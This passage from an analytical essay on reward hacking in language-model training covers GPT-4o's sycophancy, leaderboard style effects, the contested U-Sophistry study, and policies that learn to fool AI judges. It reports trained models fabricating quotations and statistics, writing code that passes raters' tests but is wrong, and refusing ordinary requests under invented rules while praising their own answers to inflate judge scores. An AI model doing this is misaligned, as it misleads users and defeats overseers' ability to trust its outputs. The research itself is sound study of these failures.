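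A small invented example shows how adding one signal could do this. Suppose that agreeing with the user lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5, and that the thumbs reward has weight w in the total. The overall gap in favour of agreement is then

−0.2 + 0.5w

With w at 0.3, the gap is −0.05, and at β = 10 a model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing 38% of the time. With w at 0.5, the gap is +0.05 and the model would agree 62% of the time. At 0.7, it would agree 82% of the time. A fairly small change in weight can therefore turn a model that usually corrects its users' mistakes into one that usually repeats them, even though the primary reward is still higher for correction. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

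OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users mostly click soon after reading an answer, before they can act on any advice in it, so a click can reflect how the answer felt more than whether it was right.

OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally showed good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the test results and the users' response, despite the expert testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

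The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and how much they use the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should get more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. In OpenAI's account, only the testers noticed something wrong, perhaps because they were assessing how the model behaved and not only whether people liked it.

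The cause of the behaviour is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. OpenAI did not report results in either statement for a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. Nor did it say in either one how much more often the updated model agreed with false claims. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, but the sycophancy could have come mainly from another change or from the combination.

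It is also unclear how new the signal was. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI and quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second statement to mean that OpenAI had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward, and he called including such data risky. But in the first statement, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a usual part of how it shapes its models, so perhaps only the separate reward was new.

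OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another habit more precisely. It reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. For a rare feature, the tilted distribution multiplies the starting rate by roughly e^(β × reward gap). At β = 10, a gap of only 0.1 would make a rare word about 2.7 times as common, close to the reported rise. The real training was much messier than the formula, but the calculation shows that a small reward for goblins could have been enough.

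OpenAI's investigation led to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often on average as other responses did. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

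This is better evidence than OpenAI had for the GPT-4o update, because it compares the rewards for answers to the same task. It still doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. By the covariance formula, the word would have spread whether the reward responded to it or to the playfulness that came with it.

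Although the reward was given only for Nerdy answers, mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI had also reused some model-written answers as examples for later training, which gave the habit another way to spread.

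OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which used these words more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having had that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding product, not to use them.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Public leaderboards can reward the same habits if developers tune their models to win votes. On Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking using the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to adjust this ranking for length and formatting:

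P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the g terms measure how strongly each difference predicts the vote. The regression estimates the strengths and the g terms together. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers, (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), and then normalises the result. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before normalising) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

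Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. By the Bradley-Terry formula, one unit of extra length on the normalised scale gives an answer about 56% of the votes against an otherwise equal one. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so anyone who measured only formatting would have attributed much of the effect of length to lists.

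The adjustment changed the order of some models considerably. The table gives their overall ranks, with ties sharing a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
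| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two of the small models fell the most, and the top model stayed first. On a set of harder prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first. Before the adjustment, the two had tied overall, which puzzled people who found Claude better in use.

The adjusted ranking estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, but it does not isolate the effect of argument. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and the regression then attributes some of the votes for that explanation to length. The adjustment could therefore rank a model too low when its answers are long for good reason. LMSYS acknowledges this and calls the analysis observational. It said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would be closer to the matched-pair experiments on AI judges.

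The adjustment also covers only the features in the regression. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone, after recent models had become more emotionally expressive. A Gemini model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the regression accounted for the models' strengths and the other style features, tone had much smaller coefficients than length (0.029 for a very positive tone, against 0.238 for length). The coefficient for emojis was slightly below zero, so emojis by themselves do not seem to have won votes.

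LMArena's examples show that tone is hard to separate from content. Its example of a "very negative" answer correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Its example of a "negative" answer is rude about a riddle and also gets it wrong, concluding that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. If voters prefer cheerful answers to answers like these, they may be objecting to the correction in the first and the error in the second.

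### The Llama 4 version tuned for voters

An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped once LMArena adjusted for tone. It had become controversial a few days after Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprints, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, including the prompts, answers and votes, and changed its rules for submitting models.

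Meta's launch announcement, also reprinted by Willison, disclosed that a score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the score did not belong to the model readers could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

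The published contests give some idea of what Meta's tuning did. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Length was the strongest style feature in LMArena's regression, so the extra length may have won votes that a shorter answer with the same content would have lost.

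However, the difference between the two versions can't all be attributed to style. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation, which may have improved the content of its answers as well as their style. The statement and news reports don't describe the training in detail, so it isn't known whether Meta trained on a reward model fitted to such votes, wrote new examples, or tried several versions and submitted the one people liked best. A fair test would be to rewrite the two versions' answers to the same length and layout and ask new voters to compare them.

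### The leaderboard since 2025

LMArena has since changed how it handles several of these problems. In August 2025, its *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes differently for models with web search than for ordinary chat. LMArena returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model, which has no style correction, while it studied the difference. In September, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking scores as preliminary for models that a developer tests anonymously and then releases, until enough new votes come in.

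If a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably inflated by luck. A fresh set of votes will remove the luck, but not an advantage that comes from length or tone, because the new voters are likely to have the same tastes as the old ones.

LMArena's video leaderboard could help test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. People can also vote on videos made from other users' prompts, and since August 2025, LMArena has published a separate ranking based only on votes from the people who wrote the prompts. Videos rarely express agreement or disagreement with a user, though, so a separate ranking of this kind would be more informative for text.

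Users' votes reflect substance as well as style. In a working paper on demand for language models, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. The estimate depends on how the economic model separates intelligence from everything else users like, and the style regression faces the same difficulty.

By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. In October, according to its *Product Changelog*, it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completing a task. Users could easily miss these faults when voting, but the index does not include sycophancy.

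In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models built from millions of users' preferences. This makes ranking faster, but the reward models can learn voters' preference for longer answers along with their judgement of quality. The old leaderboard limited how quickly developers could learn that preference, because a person had to judge every comparison. If developers can get scores from the reward models before release, they can generate thousands of answers and keep the highest-scoring ones, or train directly on the scores.

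## Training against a reward model that cannot see the evidence

Neither the GPT-4o update nor Meta's leaderboard entry came with a count of correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers to compare how often people approved of answers with how often the answers were right. The paper reported that RLHF made models more convincing without making them better at the tasks, and called this *U-Sophistry*, short for "unintended sophistry".

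A re-examination found that the reward models in the study's reading tests had never seen the stories the questions were about. The study is therefore a weaker guide to ordinary RLHF than it first seemed, but it is still a useful example of what a model learns from a judge that can't check its answers.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

The reading tests used two-option questions from QuALITY, as the debate experiment with science fiction stories did. Each text is about 5,000 tokens long. The model picks an answer and writes an argument for it. The programming test used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. Each problem has 34 official tests on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

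Wen and colleagues trained small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model fitted to human verdicts on arguments, which they took from the debate experiment.
- Also for reading, a general reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a simple rule that gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests. In a pilot, raters had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average, and the rule agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

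People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned more, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for reading.

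| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions.

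The figures also show which answers gained from the training. About half of the reading answers were right, both before and after. If W is the share of wrong answers that raters accept and R the share of right ones, then

approval = ½W + ½R, and wrong verdicts = ½W + ½(1 − R)

Adding the two changes gives the change in W, and subtracting the second from the first gives the change in R. With the task-specific reward model, W rose by about 22 points and R fell by about 10. With the Arena one, W rose by about 17 points and R fell by only 2. These estimates are rough because the share of correct answers was not exactly half. Even so, the gain in convincingness evidently went almost entirely to wrong answers.

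Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The raters used the full three minutes for both models in the reading tests, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people either. However, a text of 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, and the raters in the reading tests had three minutes. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, these raters were motivated to examine the arguments but not able to.

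### How the trained models won approval

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked about the possible effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The earlier version argued in general terms, while the trained one offered quotations with figures for how much open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated evidence. A rater agreed with the trained version's answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

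Even if the figures were genuine, they would not have supported the answer, because they are about national economies and not publishers' income. The rater seems to have responded to the presence of statistics, so the statistics were a cue in this case.

The trained model also quoted the text selectively. In one story, creatures called Belphins rule the Earth, and the question is whether they are robots or aliens. Both the earlier version of the model and the trained one wrongly chose aliens and quoted passages in support. Raters found the earlier version's quotations irrelevant but thought the trained version had supplied the evidence needed.

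Training also made the arguments more consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model kept to its answer, and the faults in its reasoning were subtler.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed the rater's tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests, which the model had learned to pass from the training reward.

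As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and people's acceptance of wrong ones rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to persuade because of the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is less clear on the reading task, where these models' arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often chose "not sure". The study counts "not sure" as disapproval, so unconvincing arguments alone would have kept acceptance of wrong answers low.

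### What the reward models and the policy could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes problems in the original study's code. Both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the text the question was about, so they could not distinguish a true argument from a false one that read equally well.

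The policy saw little of the text either. The code cut each one to about 480 tokens, or a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it found that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to settle the question. A policy that always used this information when it was there, and guessed otherwise, would be right about

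0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 56.5%

of the time. Training could therefore have raised accuracy by only six or seven points above chance. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, because a shortened text can favour one answer without proving it. The control run did improve correctness, so if it used the same shortened texts, the policy was able to learn something about which answers were right.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases. Like the lone adviser in the debate experiment, a policy that always defends "B" can learn to argue better, but its accuracy can't change. If the models in the human study also gave one letter almost every time, their flat accuracy is weak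 evidence about what RLHF does in general.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full text to both the policy and the general reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts this long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before it answered. In a further run, they kept the new model, prompts and reasoning step but withheld the text again. The reward rose during training in all three runs.

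| Run | Text | Base model and prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, repeated | Withheld from the reward model, cut for the policy | Llama 2, original prompts | Fell slightly |
| Text withheld again | Withheld from the reward model, cut for the policy | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Stayed near chance |
| Full text | Given to both | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Rose from 49% to 72% |

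The last two rows differ only in whether the text was available, and the difference in accuracy is large. With that evidence, the same kind of training that had produced persuasive guesses produced a model that was usually right.

Some of that improvement may have come from the model learning to use reading skills it already had and to finish its answers. It could read the whole text but started at 49%, no better than guessing, so it was probably not using what it had read. One training curve starts even lower, at 36%, which is hard to explain unless many answers were incomplete or in the wrong format.

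### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. The model represented people who don't have time to check a long text, and the judges in the debate experiment had not seen the stories either. They added that cutting long inputs is common, since many developers lack the computing power to train on them. They defended the word "unintended" because they had neither told the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded them for it.

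The reply reasonably defends a reward model with limited information, since people often approve answers they can't check. But the judges in the debate experiment had verified quotations, and either an opposing debater or the chance to ask questions. The reward model had none of these, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one.

Cutting the policy's text is harder to defend, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the evidence from the model that writes the answer. Developers who train a model to answer questions about documents would normally want it to read them, even if some can't afford that.

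The original paper also describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna and colleagues object that it never mentions the missing information. Their objection is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and the text is not among them. But readers could easily take the table for shorthand, and the paper neither explains the omission nor mentions that the policy's texts were cut.

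### Weaknesses in the critique

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and they changed the base model and prompts as well as the text. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and they attribute it in the original training entirely to the missing text. But the text was also missing in their own second run, and accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model or prompts must have prevented the fall, and they did not test which.

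Wen and colleagues defined the problem as approval rising while correctness stayed flat, and did not require accuracy to fall. The second run seems to fit that definition, since the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance. By that definition, the run supports the critics' broader point, because the policy improved its score without becoming more accurate until it got the text back.

The runs only partly separate two effects. Restoring the text accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The slight fall in accuracy under the original setup depended on something about the older model or its prompts. A fourth run, with Llama 2 and the full text, would complete the comparison, but most of the texts are too long for that model.

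The critique also lacks a human study, so it can't show whether people would find the new model's wrong answers more convincing. Higher accuracy doesn't rule this out. Suppose raters accepted wrong answers at the rates in the original Arena setting, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. As accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to about 20%. Users would be misled slightly less often, even though each wrong answer was much more persuasive.

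The critique does not invalidate the human results. Raters had the text and three minutes to use it, and they still accepted more wrong answers from the policy after its training. The reward model couldn't see the text, which helps explain why the policy learned to argue this way, but not why its arguments worked on people who could look things up.

The programming result is less vulnerable to this problem, because the reward came from running real tests. But the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which is a plausible alternative explanation for the tangled programs. They did not retrain the programming model to test this. The result also rests on only 10 raters, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = .049).

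### Changing only what the evaluator sees

A cleaner test would change only the evaluator's information, not the policy's. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, while the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. Another language model played the customer and compared conversations. In one version of the training it compared them straight away, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

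Training on immediate judgements raised the simulated customer's satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained on judgements made after the outcome said that no product had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, scoring each decision as −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

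| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the truthful one. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgements scored below 0 on average, which is worse than the score of 0 for buying nothing.

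Both chatbots had the product information, so this study avoids the main objection to the reading tests. It has other weaknesses, because an AI system supplied the training judgements and the shoppers were not spending their own money. The 200 people also saw only ten shopping scenarios between them, so the results are reported as more statistically significant than they should be. The differences are large enough that correcting this probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

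*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used otherwise identical shopping scenarios in which the product has the requested feature, lacks it, or the assistant has no information about it. It reports that RLHF can make assistants more prone to "bullshit", which it defines as statements made without regard for the truth. The term fits the policy in the reading tests fairly well. Most of the text was missing, so that policy usually couldn't tell which answer was right, and its false arguments were closer to bluffing than to lying.

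A reward model normally receives a model's stated reasons for an answer but not the computation that produced it, so it can reward reasons that sound acceptable but had little to do with the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) also gave the reward model information about which factors had actually caused the answer, which made misleading explanations less common in controlled settings.

### Why missing evidence favours cues

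A reward model that can't check an answer can still learn which features tend to accompany correct ones. Suppose half the answers in its training data are right, and a quotation appears in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An answer with a quotation is then right 67% of the time, and an answer without one 25% of the time, so the reward model can score answers more accurately by favouring quotations than by ignoring them.

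If a policy trained on the reward model's scores can invent quotations, it can put one in every answer without becoming more accurate. The reward model still scores each answer as if it had a 67% chance of being right, when the true chance is 50%. A quotation was weak evidence of accuracy when people wrote the answers, but after training it raises the score without indicating accuracy. A program that checks quotations against the text would remove the reward for inventing them, but not for choosing them selectively.

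Theoretical work describes two ways a policy can exploit an evaluator that cannot see everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls them "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification", following Lang and colleagues (2024). In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its work look better than it is, for instance by hiding an error message. In overjustification, the policy makes good work more visible, using effort that would have been better spent on the work itself. Overjustification doesn't require saying anything false, so a check for false statements would miss it.

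Invented citations may be an everyday example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The overall fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased it sharply in the trained models but not in the base models. A simple preference model, which was given only surface features of the citations and not whether the sources existed, preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations.

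This pattern would be expected if training had rewarded citations that nobody checked, but Naboulsi concludes only that this is possible. Assistants also learn to follow instructions, so a model asked for sources it doesn't know may invent them just to comply. Fabrication also did not increase most where the theory had predicted it would. To settle whether the reward caused the fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training, as Liang and colleagues did.

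*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) still cites Wen and colleagues for the claim that feedback from an evaluator who can't fully check an answer can teach a policy to mislead. That claim holds up reasonably well. The reading tests give much less support to the stronger claim that RLHF does this even when the judge and the policy have the information they need.

Persuasion research gives a reason to expect the weaker claim to hold, since people rely more on cues when they lack the ability to examine a message. A reward model without the text has even less of that ability than a hurried or distracted person, because it cannot look up a quotation, which the raters could do in their three minutes.

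A judge that cannot see the evidence could still assess whether an argument was consistent and relevant to the question. Both are part of argument quality, so such a judge can respond to more than length and tone. But a false argument can also be consistent and relevant, and the trained model's false arguments became more consistent. More thought might help a judge notice a contradiction or an irrelevant statistic, but it could not help the judge determine whether the Belphins were robots.

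## Training against a judge that reasons before it scores

The reward models in the reading tests lacked the evidence, so reasoning could not have shown them which answer was right. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps when a judge has the information it needs, by training policies on scores from reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The reasoning judges did far better by their main measure, but the policies trained with them got high scores by producing unhelpful answers that included assurances of their own correctness.

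### How the experiment isolates reward hacking

The reference judge, whose scores the experiment treats as correct, is gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers to ordinary prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. It was instructed to prioritize whether an answer carried out the user's request, and to treat any answer written to manipulate the judge as very poor.

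Liu and colleagues then trained smaller judges to imitate these scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score, which is a form of distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for coming close to the reference score:

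reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that missed by one point received 0.99, and one that missed by nine received 0. In practice this second step mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

The last stage used the small judges' scores to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. At intervals, the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts, but training did not use these scores.

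In ordinary RLHF, a reward model's scores can rise while people's ratings fall simply because the people who rate the finished model have different tastes from those who labelled the data. That can't happen here, because the same judge did both jobs. If J is the small judge's score, R the reference judge's score and q the true quality of an answer, then

J − q = (J − R) + (R − q)

The experiment measures J − R cleanly but doesn't measure R − q, so a policy that also fools the reference judge looks like a success.

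### Similar in a test, different in training

The fine-tuned judges all agreed fairly well with the reference judge on a test set of 738 examples. The table gives the scores as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It includes several variants that Liu and colleagues built to find out what made the difference.

| Judge | Size | Agreement | Policies, as marked by the reference judge |
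|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| No reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 14B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning | 4B | 85.9 | High marks |
| Reasoning | 8B | 89.3 | High marks |
| Reasoning, without distillation | 4B | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, without distillation | 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, low effort | 8B | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
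| Reasoning, medium effort | 8B | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high |

A judge's agreement was almost no help in predicting how well it would work in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking. The 4B reasoning judge had lower agreement than either 14B judge, but policies trained with it got high scores from the reference judge.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge kept getting higher scores from that judge, in most cases reaching the maximum of 9, but its scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger judges raised the peak reference score and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

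*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar effect of judge size on school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning. When a small policy was trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, its acceptance rate rose from 68% to almost 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it had started.

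Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges improved slowly on the reference judge's scores for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. With the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B), the scores still eventually fell, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

### What the policies had learned

The steep climb came from one repeated strategy rather than better answers. Liu and colleagues found it throughout the more than 100 answers they read by the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy declined an ordinary request, justified this with a made-up rule, and praised its own answer. Some of the text also seemed designed to confuse the judge about where the answer ended.

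Liu and colleagues had already included a warning against manipulation in the reference judge's instructions, based on tricks they saw in early runs. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this strategy specifically, but the strategy still worked.

Another judge, GPT-4.1, did the same. It compared the policy's creative writing with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of the benchmark used in the sarcasm experiment. The 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of the comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which were much stronger models. The benchmark's correction for style, similar to the one on the chat leaderboard, did not expose the strategy and slightly raised the policy's score, from 85.6% to 89.6%.

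The policy scored lower, at 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts, many of which are about software and mathematics. That is still suspiciously high, since a 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation scored 8.2%. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama one, perhaps because they started from different models.

Liu and colleagues also trained judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring one. The reward for each of the eight answers was the share of the other seven it beat. This took about six times as long, so they tried it only with 8B judges and the Llama policy. The reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of test pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. Training against the reasoning judge again produced high marks, while training against the non-reasoning judge again produced reward hacking.

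The policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It praised itself and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked the other answer down for missing them.

### Why the test missed it

Training can expose errors in a judge that a static test misses, because the policy keeps generating new answers. Suppose a judge overrates a kind of answer that turns up once in 10,000. A test of 738 examples has about a 93% chance of containing none. Over 1,200 training steps with at least 1,024 answers each, the policy would produce more than 120 of them even if their frequency stayed the same. Their frequency would actually rise, because each inflated score makes the policy more likely to produce that kind of answer again.

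Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how this search proceeds. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems with AI judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a bare claim to be correct. For each kind of worthless answer they calculated, before training,

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

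With 256 answers per step, a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only once in 1,000 answers has an exposure of 0.23. A trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time but the policy writes once in 100 answers has an exposure of 1.5, so the policy should exploit it first. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to spread always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance.

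These tricks were so rare in the original policy that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning, so the exact figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. But the formula may explain why the climb under the reasoning judges came so late. A long, coordinated strategy is probably very rare at first, and it can spread only after the policy has happened to produce enough pieces of it. Lyu and colleagues also saw some tricks overtake others, and when this happened, the judge accepted the later trick more often than the earlier one.

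### Thinking, or copying the reference judge

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges more effective in training, provided the judges learn from the reference judge's reasoning and think for long enough. The result could also mean that the small judges inherited the reference judge's flaw. A policy that learned to fool a small judge would then fool the reference judge too and get high marks in the experiment.

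The variants without distillation support this second reading. Those judges also reasoned before scoring and agreed with the reference judge almost as often, but the policies trained against them learned tricks that did not work on the reference judge. An untuned Qwen3 4B, used as a reasoning judge, also produced only small gains in the reference judge's marks, so reasoning alone was not enough to produce large ones.

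The rubric results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The reference judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, which gave the 14B non-reasoning judge some of the reference judge's standards but not its way of applying them. The rubrics raised agreement but did not stop the hacking.

The effort variants can't separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of copying the reference judge. The low-effort judge averaged 43 tokens of reasoning, the medium one 200 and the high one 982, and policies trained against higher-effort judges got higher marks. Each judge had learned from reasoning that the reference judge wrote at the same level of effort, so a longer chain of thought gave the small judge both more time to think and more of the reference judge's habits to copy. If the policies trained against the high-effort judge used the strategy that Liu and colleagues found,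 their higher marks reflect more successful deception.

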